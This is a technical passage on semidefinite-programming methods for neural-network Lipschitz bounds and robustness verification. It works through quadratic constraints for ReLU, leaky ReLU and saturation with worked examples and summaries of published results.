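In a deeper network, every diagonal block except the last gains a term containing −αβ and the next layer's weights and multipliers. Xu and Sivaranjani write out this general matrix block by block, but with the opposite sign and divided by ρ, so their unknown F is 1/ρ and their bound is √(1/F). *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses L for the square of the Lipschitz bound, which can also cause errors when copying formulas.

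Neurons may also have different slope intervals, in which case α and β become diagonal matrices. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses this form for slope bounds that hold only on a region of inputs. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies the SDP to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, and notes that tighter slope bounds have given significantly tighter Lipschitz bounds. It also bounds the network's sensitivity to only those inputs that a particular equipment failure affects. The LMI for such a bound needs only the corresponding columns of W₀.

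The original definition of a slope restriction requires α ≥ 0, and Fazlyab and colleagues state that all activation functions used in deep learning meet it. GELU does not, since its slope falls to about −0.13. The derivation above never uses the sign of α, so the LMI remains sound, but a negative α makes the −αβ term positive, which makes the LMI harder to satisfy. Some fast algorithms also lose their guarantees. For example, the proof that each step of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* has a solution assumes αβ ≥ 0.

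### Two neurons by hand

A network with one input x and hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can output their sum, |x|, or their difference, x. Both functions have Lipschitz constant 1. The hidden weights are (1, −1), and the output weights are (1, 1) for the sum and (1, −1) for the difference. Each of these vectors has length √2, so the norm product is 2 in both cases.

The slope constraints are Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) ≥ 0 and Δw₂(−Δx − Δw₂) ≥ 0. Exchanging the two neurons and reversing the sign of x leaves the problem unchanged, so one multiplier λ can serve for both. For the sum, the expression that must be non-positive is

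(Δw₁ + Δw₂)² − ρΔx² + λ[Δx(Δw₁ − Δw₂) − Δw₁² − Δw₂²].

With λ = 2, expanding and collecting terms gives

−(Δw₁ − Δw₂ − Δx)² + (1 − ρ)Δx².

This is never positive once ρ = 1, so the SDP certifies the correct Lipschitz constant, 1. A smaller λ fails because the expression would be positive when Δx = 0 and Δw₁ = Δw₂ ≠ 0.

For the difference, the first term is (Δw₁ − Δw₂)², and the best multiplier is λ = 4. The expression becomes

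−(Δw₁ − Δw₂ − 2Δx)² − 2(Δw₁ + Δw₂)² + (4 − ρ)Δx²,

which requires ρ ≥ 4. The bound is 2, no better than the norm product and twice the true constant.

For any ρ below 4, the expression is positive at Δw₁ = Δx and Δw₂ = −Δx, a change that occurs only when both neurons are active. The neurons are never active together with zero biases, but the LMI must also cover other biases, as in the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(b − x). With both biases equal to 10, the output near x = 0 is 2x, so the LMI cannot soundly give a bound below 2. No choice of biases gives the sum a slope above 1, because the two slopes cancel when both neurons are active.

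For slopes in [α, β], the same calculation with a multiplier of 2 gives a bound of β − α for the sum. If the slopes lie in [½, 1], for example, the SDP gives a bound of ½, while the norm product still gives 2.

Fazlyab and colleagues judge their bounds against a common yardstick, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The same example shows that it can exceed the constant. For the difference with zero biases, the norm is |1 · 1 + (−1)(−1)| = 2, while the constant is 1. The norm is a lower limit on the bounds that incremental constraints for ReLU can prove, because these constraints allow Δw = Δv in every neuron, and suitable biases make this happen. The paper's bounds for trained digit classifiers come close to this limit, so there is little room for improvement without using the biases. The true constants could still be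 lower than the norm, so this result does not establish the paper's conclusion that the bounds are equally close to them.

### Solving the program for large networks

Solving the full LMI becomes slow well before networks reach a practical size. On a nine-core processor, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Using a single multiplier for the whole larger layer cut the time to 8 minutes. For deep networks, they split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons. The product is a valid upper bound, but at each split it reintroduces the assumption that makes the norm product loose.

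Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the large matrix without cutting the network. For slopes in [0, 1] they divide the LMI by ρ, reverse its sign and eliminate one layer at a time. Starting from M₀ = I, each hidden layer gives

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢ₋₁Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢ₋₁ᵀΛᵢ.

The large LMI holds strictly if and only if every Mᵢ is positive definite and the last one stays positive definite after subtracting F·WᵀW, where W is the output weight matrix. Each of these matrices is only as large as one layer. The decomposition is exact, but the choice of multipliers loosens the bound because the algorithms fix each Λᵢ before they reach the later layers.

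The more accurate algorithm, ECLipsE, chooses Λᵢ with a small SDP that includes the next layer's weights. The faster one, ECLipsE-Fast, uses 2/‖Wᵢ₋₁Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢ₋₁ᵀ‖ as the multiplier for the whole layer and solves no SDP. In the two-neuron example, after division by ρ, the best multipliers are 2 for the sum and 1 for the difference. ECLipsE-Fast uses 1 for both because its formula does not contain the output weights. Its bound for the difference is 2, as before, but its bound for the sum is looser, √2 instead of 1.

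Wang and colleagues review later methods. Several variants of ECLipsE-Fast keep the layer-by-layer recursion but change the formula for the multiplier, which often gives tighter bounds. EP-LipSDP turns the full SDP into an eigenvalue optimization problem that first-order methods can solve with much less memory, while keeping the optimal bound.

When the network is part of a feedback loop, reducing it to a single Lipschitz bound can discard information about how it interacts with the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues therefore use a fast Lipschitz algorithm only to fix the multipliers of every layer except the last, then choose the last layer's multipliers together with the unknowns that describe the rest of the loop. The size of the remaining LMIs depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

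### Every incremental constraint that a ReLU layer satisfies

LipSDP uses one slope constraint per neuron, but a ReLU layer might satisfy other quadratic inequalities in Δv and Δw that would tighten the bound. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes all of them using copositive matrices, whose quadratic forms are non-negative on all vectors with non-negative entries.

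Let M be the matrix of a proposed incremental constraint for n neurons. The test for whether it is valid has three steps.

1. Stack the pre-activations for the two inputs, v and v′, into one vector of length 2n. The outputs w and w′ are then the outputs of a single ReLU layer with 2n neurons, so a constraint on differences becomes a pointwise constraint on this larger layer.
2. Fix which of the 2n neurons are active. Each pre-activation is then a non-negative number z with a known sign, and each output is either z or 0. Both Δv and Δw are linear in the vector of these numbers.
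3. Substitute them into the quadratic form of M. This gives a quadratic form in 2n non-negative variables, and it has to be non-negative for all their values, so its matrix must be copositive.

There are 2²ⁿ = 4ⁿ ways to choose the active neurons, so M must pass 4ⁿ tests. These cases cover every pair of inputs.

For a single neuron, Δw equals Δv if both copies are active, equals 0 if neither is, and lies between 0 and Δv if only one is. Together these cases fill the bow tie of the sector [0, 1] exactly, and each of n neurons can be anywhere in its own bow tie, independently of the others. The cases where both copies or neither copy is active lie on the edges of the bow tie and add nothing to the mixed cases, so 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ tests are enough. Although the set describes ReLU, all its constraints also hold for tanh, sigmoid and every other function with slopes in [0, 1], because their differences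 lie in the same bow ties.

So the slope constraints already describe the possible differences exactly. LipSDP loses accuracy at a later stage, when the S-procedure adds the constraints up. With a single neuron it loses nothing, but with several, some valid inequalities are not weighted sums of the slope constraints and a non-negative quadratic form. Vahedi Noori and colleagues give a new one:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

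The inequality holds if Δw₁ and Δw₂ have the same sign or one of them is zero, because both terms are then non-negative. Otherwise, let Δw₁ be positive and Δw₂ negative. Since slopes lie in [0, 1], an output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so Δv₁ ≥ Δw₁ and Δv₂ ≤ Δw₂. Hence Δv₁ − Δv₂ is at least |Δw₁| + |Δw₂|, whose square is at least 4|Δw₁Δw₂|. The inequality therefore holds, even with 4 in place of 2, in which case Δv₁ = Δw₁ = 1 and Δv₂ = Δw₂ = −1 give equality.

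No choice of slope multipliers can reproduce this inequality. If λ₁ and λ₂ could, then subtracting the weighted slope constraints from the left side would leave a quadratic form that is never negative. For Δv₁ = Δv₂ = t, that remainder is

2Δw₁Δw₂ + λ₁Δw₁² + λ₂Δw₂² − t(λ₁Δw₁ + λ₂Δw₂).

It is linear in t, so it is non-negative for every t only if both multipliers are zero. That leaves 2Δw₁Δw₂, which can be negative. The inequality thus relates two neurons in a way that is sound for differences, unlike the invalid constraint in the original LipSDP paper.

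The function v − φ(v) also has slopes in [0, 1]. Replacing each Δw by Δv − Δw therefore gives another valid inequality:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2(Δv₁ − Δw₁)(Δv₂ − Δw₂) ≥ 0.

A network with one input and two outputs shows how such a constraint tightens a bound. Let both hidden neurons receive x, with any biases, and let the outputs be w₁ − w₂/2 and (√3/2)w₂. Then

‖Δf‖² = Δw₁² − Δw₁Δw₂ + Δw₂².

Each Δw is between 0 and Δx, so this never exceeds Δx², and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The norm product gives √3, about 1.73. The SDP with separate slope constraints gives √(9/8), about 1.061, with both multipliers at 3/2. Now add the last inequality with multiplier ½ and lower the slope multipliers to 1. Since Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δx, the full expression for ρ = 1 is

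Δw₁² − Δw₁Δw₂ + Δw₂² − Δx² + Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) + Δw₂(Δx − Δw₂) + (Δx − Δw₁)(Δx − Δw₂).

All the terms cancel, which proves the exact constant.

Such constraints do not always help. Even the complete set does not include the biases, so it still gives a Lipschitz bound of 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The full set is impractical beyond a handful of neurons. Ten neurons have about a million tests, and 200 neurons have about 10¹²⁰. Even without the redundant tests, the number doubles with every neuron. Each test is also hard, since deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known or expected. A solver can instead require each matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with non-negative entries. Every such sum is copositive, so the bound stays sound. But some copositive matrices larger than 4 × 4, the size for two neurons,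 cannot be written this way. A compromise that needs less computation is to add the two-neuron inequalities above for selected pairs, since a layer of 200 neurons has only 19,900 pairs.

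## ReLU: exact description and sector approximation

Three conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w(w − v) = 0.

The complementarity equation w(w − v) = 0 allows only w = 0 and w = v, and the inequalities w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v rule out the smaller of the two, so w = max(v, 0). Raghunathan and colleagues substitute these conditions for every ReLU in a classifier, which makes the search for the worst attack an equivalent problem with only linear and quadratic constraints. They introduce error only when they relax this non-convex problem to an SDP.

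### What the sector alone discards

The sector [0, 1] relaxes the equation w(w − v) = 0 to w(w − v) ≤ 0 and drops both linear inequalities. Since the ReLU is the upper edge of the bow-tie region this leaves, the sector allows values of w that are too small but never too large. For v between −1 and 1, w can be as low as −1.

A one-neuron feedback loop shows how conservative the sector approximation can be. Let the next state be −k·ReLU(x) for some gain k > 0. A negative state goes to 0, and a positive state becomes negative and then goes to 0, so the loop reaches 0 within two steps for every k. The sector proves stability only for k < 1, because it also contains the line w = v, for which the next state is −kx, and that loop does not settle when k ≥ 1. Slope constraints don't help, because the line w = v satisfies those too.

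Adding w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v to the sector condition w(w − v) ≤ 0 recovers the exact ReLU, because the two linear constraints imply w(w − v) ≥ 0 and the product must therefore be zero. But the S-procedure only adds constraints and never multiplies them, so it cannot derive w(w − v) ≥ 0 from the linear constraints. The program must include this inequality separately, which it can do by imposing w(w − v) = 0 with a multiplier of either sign.

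### One neuron in a semidefinite program

An SDP cannot contain the products v², vw and w² directly, because its constraints must be linear in the unknowns. The standard remedy, called lifting, replaces the products with new variables X, Y and Z. For a neuron with l ≤ v ≤ u, the constraints become

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, Z = Y, X ≤ (l + u)v − lu,

where the last one is the interval constraint (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0 multiplied out. Requiring X = v², Y = vw and Z = w² would bring back the non-convex problem. The SDP asks only that the matrix

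[1, v, w; v, X, Y; w, Y, Z]

be positive semidefinite. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, trace the looseness of these programs to this step, since the new variables can be larger than the products they stand for.

How much larger w can become follows from a single test vector. The quadratic form of a positive semidefinite matrix is non-negative at every vector, so take (2w − v, 1, −2). Since Z = Y, most terms cancel, and what remains is X − (2w − v)² ≥ 0. Combining this with the limit on X gives

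(2w − v)² ≤ (l + u)v − lu,

and moving v² to the right-hand side turns it into

4w(w − v) ≤ (v − l)(u − v).

The right-hand side is 0 in the exact description but positive in the SDP, except at the two ends of the interval. The matrix constraint adds no further restriction on v and w, because if they satisfy this inequality and the two linear ones, then X = (l + u)v − lu and Y = Z = w(2w − v) satisfy every constraint.

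Solving for w gives the upper limit w ≤ (v + √((l + u)v − lu))/2. This limit is usually compared with the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph on the interval. For l < 0 < u, the triangle's upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the SDP's limit passes through the same endpoints. If l = −u, the square root is constant and the limit coincides with the line; with l = −1 and u = 1, both are w ≤ (1 + v)/2. For any other such interval, the SDP's limit is a curve that lies above the line between the endpoints.

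| l | u | v | True w | Largest w, triangle | Largest w, SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, the neuron's input never changes sign, so the ReLU is linear on the interval and the triangle shrinks to its graph. The SDP is still loose there. For l = −4 and u = 1, it even permits w = 25/24 at v = 7/12, although the true output never exceeds 1 on that interval.

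Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric picture of the same bound. The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are dot products of vectors, here one vector each for 1, v and w. The vector for 1 has unit length, and the values of v and w are the components of their vectors along it. Complementarity makes w's vector perpendicular to the difference between w's and v's vectors, so its tip lies on a sphere that has v's vector as a diameter. The value of w can therefore be at most (v + √X)/2. The looseness comes from the part of v's vector perpendicular to the vector for 1, and it grows with X. Deeper networks therefore need limits on X at every layer. Without them at the intermediate layers, the SDP left more than 90% of test images uncertified.

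In the one-neuron program, replacing the equation by the sector inequality w(w − v) ≤ 0 loses nothing. The identity

2w − v − 1 + 2w(v − w) + ½(1 − v²) = −½(2w − v − 1)²

proves w ≤ (1 + v)/2 for l = −1 and u = 1. It uses the sector with multiplier 2 and the interval with multiplier ½, so it never needs a multiplier of the other sign. More generally, suppose a solution has Z < Y. Raising Z until it equals Y keeps the matrix positive semidefinite, because Z is on the diagonal, and it leaves v and w unchanged.

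This argument fails when something else limits w². Deeper networks usually have constraints such as w² ≤ uw, which can stop Z from rising far enough. The argument can also fail when the property to be proved contains w². For example, vw − w² is always 0 for a ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 1, the equation gives 0, while the inequality gives an upper bound of ¼, reached at v = w = 0 with X = 1, Y = ½ and Z = ¼.

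### Several neurons together

The triangle treats every neuron separately, while the SDP has a single matrix for all of them. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs between −ε and ε and two neurons,

w₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), w₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

whose sum is to be bounded. The true maximum is 2ε. Each pre-activation lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the triangle gives wᵢ ≤ vᵢ/2 + ε. The sum is then at most x₁ + 2ε, which can reach 3ε.

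In the SDP, each neuron satisfies wᵢ ≤ (vᵢ + √Xᵢ)/2, where Xᵢ stands for vᵢ². Since (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², X₁ + X₂ is at most 4ε², whereas the triangle relaxation in effect allows X₁ and X₂ to both equal 4ε². The sum √X₁ + √X₂ is largest when X₁ = X₂ = 2ε², where it equals 2√2ε, so the bound on w₁ + w₂ is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

This advantage grows with the number of inputs. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while with high probability the SDP's bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). They also tested three classifiers of handwritten digits that had not been trained to suit the SDP, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.1. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images on which an attack succeeded and the percentage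 that each relaxation failed to certify.

| Network | Attack succeeded | SDP failed | Linear program failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with a gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Two layers, trained with a linear-programming bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Four layers, trained on attacked images | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The linear program comes close only on the network trained to suit it. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear program took about 5.

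### Cuts that tighten the program

A simple way to fix the one-neuron looseness is to add the triangle's upper edge to the SDP. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) does this for every neuron. The resulting bound is at least as good as those of the original SDP and the linear program, neither of which is always better than the other. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the original SDP verified fewer images than the linear program at three of the perturbation sizes tested.

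Batten and colleagues also split the large matrix into one smaller matrix per pair of neighbouring layers, which leaves the bound unchanged. For the network trained on attacked images, the verified share rose from 82% to 91%, close to the upper limit of 94% found by attacks, and the time per image fell from over an hour to under three minutes. The gap was still large for a deep network with nine layers of 100 neurons, where the method verified 35% of images and the linear program 18%, against an upper limit of 86%.

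Lan and colleagues add further cuts by multiplying pairs of known linear inequalities. For example, w ≥ 0 and x ≥ l give w(x − l) ≥ 0, which is linear in the lifted variables because wx is one of them. A large network has too many such pairs, so the method adds the cuts in stages, starting with those associated with the largest weights. The certified share rose from 35% to 70% on networks of about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% on networks of about 10,000.

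They leave out the product of w − v for two different neurons, on the ground that positive semidefiniteness is the stronger condition. That is true of squares but not of products between neurons. In the two-neuron example, the SDP reaches 2.41ε at v₁ = v₂ = ε and w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.21ε. There the lifted variables give (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂) the value −0.21ε², although both factors are non-negative for a ReLU. The same point satisfies the triangle cuts and Lan and colleagues' product cuts, so none of those improves the bound. Adding the single constraint

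(w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂) ≥ 0

to the original SDP lowers the bound to 4ε/√3, about 2.31ε.

The next step is to require every such product to be non-negative. Each neuron can be written as two non-negative numbers, w and w − v, at least one of which is zero. The matrix of all products of these numbers, the constant 1 and the slack in the input limits has only non-negative entries. It is also completely positive, meaning that it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with non-negative entries. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) uses this structure to unify the SDPs of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues. Optimising over completely positive matrices gives the exact answer, but even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

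A doubly non-negative matrix is positive semidefinite and has non-negative entries, and a solver can handle this weaker requirement. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compared it with an exact solver on 100 ReLU networks, and the bounds matched in 95% of cases. They report that earlier experiments that did not require non-negative entries produced relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

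The doubly non-negative program is as large as the network, so Zhang and colleagues replace the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Solution times then grew roughly linearly with network size instead of cubically. The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not a valid bound. A separate check must confirm that the solution is also optimal for the original program. The usual check relies on a unique set of multipliers, which this program lacks, so Zhang and colleagues search the possible sets for one that proves optimality.

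Other methods approach the exact answer iteratively. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) generates linear cuts that exclude the current loose optimum, and its error tends to zero as the number of rounds increases. Lan and colleagues consider it unlikely to scale, since each round solves a full SDP. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, by Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, combines eigenvector-based cuts with splitting the problem into cases, which can also bring the error to zero. For large networks, *SDP-CROWN*, by Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), avoids solving an SDP. It uses SDP principles to derive a linear bound that captures some of the coupling between neurons, with one extra parameter per layer, and inserts this bound into a fast method that passes linear bounds through the network.

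### Three families of constraints for a ReLU layer

Stability proofs use multipliers instead of lifting. For a layer of n neurons, the known quadratic constraints without the constant 1 fall into three families.

**Complementarity.** Each neuron contributes qᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) = 0, where the multiplier qᵢ can have either sign.

**Products of non-negative quantities.** The 2n numbers w₁ − v₁, …, wₙ − vₙ, w₁, …, wₙ are all non-negative. A copositive matrix Q has a non-negative quadratic form at every vector with non-negative entries, so any such Q gives a valid constraint. The simplest choices of Q have only non-negative entries, and their quadratic forms are weighted sums of products such as w₁w₂ and w₁(w₂ − v₂).

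**Slope constraints between neurons.** Each pair of neurons satisfies the chord constraint met earlier,

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0.

The general form of this family is wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are at most 0 and each row and column has a non-negative sum.

The first two families of constraints prove that the feedback loop on which the sector failed is stable. Let w and w′ be the neuron's outputs at two successive steps. The second pre-activation is −kw, so complementarity gives w′(w′ + kw) = 0, or w′² = −kww′. The product constraint ww′ ≥ 0 makes the right-hand side non-positive, so w′ = 0, and the state is 0 after two steps for every gain k. This proof relates the neuron's outputs at two different times, which a one-step analysis cannot do. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*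 (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes such relations by treating N successive steps of a recurrent network as one larger step with N times as many neurons.

The slope family is redundant for a ReLU once the other two are present. Expanding the inequality for two neurons gives

w₁(v₁ − w₁) + w₂(v₂ − w₂) + w₁(w₂ − v₂) + w₂(w₁ − v₁) ≥ 0.

The first two terms are zero by complementarity, and the last two are products of non-negative quantities. The same holds for a general Q. Its diagonal entries multiply complementarity terms, which are zero. Its off-diagonal entries multiply wᵢ(vⱼ − wⱼ), and neither factor is ever positive, so their products are non-negative. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* uses this to prove that adding the slope family to the other two yields no new constraints.

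So a program for ReLU does better with the separate products than with the slope constraints. A slope constraint assigns one multiplier to both w₁(w₂ − v₂) and w₂(w₁ − v₁), while the product family gives each its own multiplier and also includes w₁w₂ and (w₁ − v₁)(w₂ − v₂). Fazlyab and colleagues use complementarity, the two linear inequalities and the slope constraints, but not the separate products. The slope constraints can tighten the bound in their semidefinite program (SDP), but *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that this SDP is exact without them under certain conditions. The slope constraints remain useful for tanh and sigmoid because those functions do not satisfy complementarity.

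Scaling the ReLU's input by a non-negative number scales its output by the same number, so each neuron's v and w can be rescaled in any valid constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues show that this adds nothing to their combination of the three families, because rescaling a product of non-negative quantities only changes its multiplier. Rescaling can help a program that uses the slope family alone, since it can turn a doubly hyperdominant matrix into one that is not.

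### The complete set

Are there any other quadratic constraints? *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* answers this with a test that accepts every valid constraint and no others. Let M be the matrix of a proposed constraint on (v, w) for n neurons, and let D be a diagonal matrix with entries +1 for active neurons and −1 for inactive ones. The constraint holds for every v if and only if

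[D; ½(I + D)]ᵀ M [D; ½(I + D)]

is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ choices of D.

The proof applies the earlier argument for incremental constraints to a single copy of the layer. If z is the vector of absolute values of the pre-activations, then v = Dz and w = ½(I + D)z. For each pattern of active neurons, the constraint therefore becomes a quadratic form in z with the matrix above, where z can be any non-negative vector.

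For one neuron and M = [a, b; b, c], the test requires a + 2b + c ≥ 0 in the active case and a ≥ 0 in the inactive case. The sector's matrix [0, 1; 1, −2] and its negative both make these expressions 0, so the multiplier for complementarity can have either sign.

For two or more neurons, only the ReLU and its flipped version −ReLU(−v), which equals min(v, 0), satisfy every constraint in the complete set. Any quadratic form takes the same values on both graphs, because replacing (v, w) by (−v, −w) maps one graph onto the other without changing the form's value. Other functions are excluded because complementarity requires each neuron's output to be 0 or v, the constraints wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0 prevent outputs from having opposite signs, and the constraints (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 then fix the choice. The paper states the theorem for any number of neurons, but a single neuron has no such products, so the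 functions w = v and w = 0 also satisfy the constraints.

The flipped function does not affect stability analysis of a feedback loop without biases. Reversing the sign of every signal turns a trajectory of the ReLU loop into a trajectory of the flipped one, so either both loops are stable or neither is. It can affect bounds on outputs, however, as the sum ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows. This sum is never negative, but it is never positive when the flipped function replaces ReLU, so constraints without the constant 1 cannot be used to prove its sign. Including the constant allows the constraint w ≥ 0, which rules out the flipped function.

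### The complete set in a feedback loop

The paper tests the benefit of the complete set on a linear system with four states in feedback with four ReLUs. A gain α scales the effect of the ReLUs. The program searches for a matrix P, which defines an energy-like function of the state, and a constraint matrix M from the chosen set that together satisfy an LMI. If it finds them, the loop is stable, and the LMI also bounds the ratio of output size to disturbance size.

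With complementarity and products, the program proved stability for α up to 0.699. With the complete set, it proved stability for α up to about 1.1016, and its bounds on the disturbance ratio were also lower. The complete set added little computation time, taking 22.1 seconds for 20 values of α compared with 17.5 seconds for complementarity and products.

The way the solver handles copositivity is a more likely explanation for this gap, although the paper takes it as an indication that the two simpler families are a strictly smaller set. Suppose a constraint holds strictly for a ReLU layer, meaning that its quadratic form is positive whenever v is not zero. Because of complementarity, adding any multiple of Σwᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) doesn't change the constraint on the ReLU's graph. When w and w − v are treated as independent non-negative vectors, the form is already positive close to the points where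 every product wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ) is zero, and a large enough multiple of the sum makes it positive everywhere else. The form is then copositive in w and w − v, so the original constraint belongs to the two simpler families combined.

This argument may not cover constraints that hold only with equality at some inputs. However, the LMI must hold strictly, so M can be changed slightly to make such a constraint strict without violating the LMI. Both programs would therefore prove stability up to the same gain if a solver could handle copositivity exactly.

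A solver uses the sufficient condition for copositivity from the previous section, which is exact only for matrices up to 4 × 4. With four neurons, the simpler families need one copositive matrix of size 8 × 8, so the condition can reject valid choices. The complete set needs 2⁴ = 16 copositive matrices, one for each pattern of active neurons, but each is only 4 × 4, so the condition rejects no valid choices. Checking the patterns separately produced the larger gain.

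For one or two neurons, the simpler families are enough, since their matrix is at most 4 × 4. For three or four, the complete set is exact and still takes little computation. With five or more neurons, neither program is exact. The complete set still never gives a worse bound than the simpler families, but it needs 2ⁿ matrices for n neurons instead of a single 2n × 2n matrix.

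## Leaky ReLU, saturation, max-pooling and sorting activations

Every function in this section can be written using ReLUs and linear maps, so the constraints from the previous section apply by substitution. This loses no accuracy for leaky ReLU, but for saturation and MaxMin, which sorts two values, the accuracy depends on how the function is written in terms of ReLUs.

### Leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU outputs v for positive inputs and αv for negative ones, with a small α such as 0.1. It equals αv + (1 − α)r with r = ReLU(v), so r = (w − αv)/(1 − α). Inserting this into the ReLU conditions r ≥ 0, r ≥ v and r(r − v) = 0 and cancelling positive factors gives

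w ≥ αv, w ≥ v, (w − αv)(w − v) = 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues use the same description for any function max(αv, βv). For α = 0.1 and β = 1, the equality is w² − 1.1vw + 0.1v² = 0. Its matrix is [−0.2, 1.1; 1.1, −2], and its multiplier can have either sign. Relaxing the equality to ≤ gives the sector [0.1, 1], which at v = −1 permits every w from −1 to −0.1, while the true output is −0.1. The constraints on products between neurons also apply, for example (w₁ − 0.1v₁)(w₂ − 0.1v₂) ≥ 0.

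The two inequalities require α < 1. If α, the slope for negative inputs, exceeds 1, the function is the smaller of the two lines, and both inequalities reverse.

In matrix form, (v, r) = R(v, w) with R = [1, 0; −1/9, 10/9] for α = 0.1. A ReLU constraint with matrix M becomes a leaky ReLU constraint with matrix RᵀMR. Since R is invertible, every constraint on leaky ReLU comes from exactly one constraint on ReLU. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* proves this for every function A₀v + A₁F(A₂v) with A₁ and A₂ invertible, and obtains the complete set for leaky ReLU from it. For one neuron, a matrix [a, b; b, c] gives a valid constraint on leaky ReLU exactly when a + 2b + c ≥ 0 and a + 0.2b + 0.01c ≥ 0. Both expressions are 0 for the matrix above.

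The same substitution works for differences, with Δr = (Δw − αΔv)/(1 − α). It turns the slope interval [0, 1] into [α, 1], and the two-neuron inequality from the section on Lipschitz bounds becomes, for α = 0.1,

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + (2/0.81)(Δw₁ − 0.1Δv₁)(Δw₂ − 0.1Δv₂) ≥ 0.

### Saturation and the dead zone

Saturation clips its input to the interval [−1, 1], so

sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1.

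If p and q are the outputs of the two ReLUs, then w = p − q − 1, which describes w exactly with one extra unknown. Because the two ReLUs share the input v, their chord constraint is (p − q)(2 − (p − q)) ≥ 0, which is equivalent to the range limit 1 − w² ≥ 0. A program that treats p and q as unrelated neurons omits this constraint.

The loss is worse for differences. The separate slope constraints allow q to rise with v while p stays constant, so w could fall at slope −1. For example, the dead zone v − sat(v) is 0 between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the two-ReLU form gives a bound of 2. Using saturation's slope interval [0, 1] directly gives the correct bound of 1.

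For pointwise constraints there is also a direct route. Since sat(v) is the point of [−1, 1] closest to v, it lies between v and any other number g in that interval:

(w − v)(w − g) ≤ 0 whenever |g| ≤ 1.

This is the generalised sector condition of anti-windup control, the branch of control engineering that deals with actuators at their limits. The usual form uses the dead-zone output z = v − w and h = v − g, and reads z(z − h) ≤ 0 whenever |v − h| ≤ 1. Different choices of g give several familiar constraints:

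- g = 0 gives the sector [0, 1].
- g = v/5 gives the sector [0.2, 1], which is valid for |v| ≤ 5.
- g = 1 and g = −1 give (w − v)(w − 1) ≤ 0 and (w − v)(w + 1) ≤ 0. Together with 1 − w² ≥ 0, they describe saturation exactly and for every v. If w is strictly between −1 and 1, they force w = v; if w = 1, they force v ≥ 1; and if w = −1, they force v ≤ −1.

The dead-zone form alone gives no improvement, because z = v − w is an invertible change of variables. The sector [0, 1] for z is the same inequality as the sector [0, 1] for w, and the local sector [0, 0.8] for z is the same as [0.2, 1] for w.

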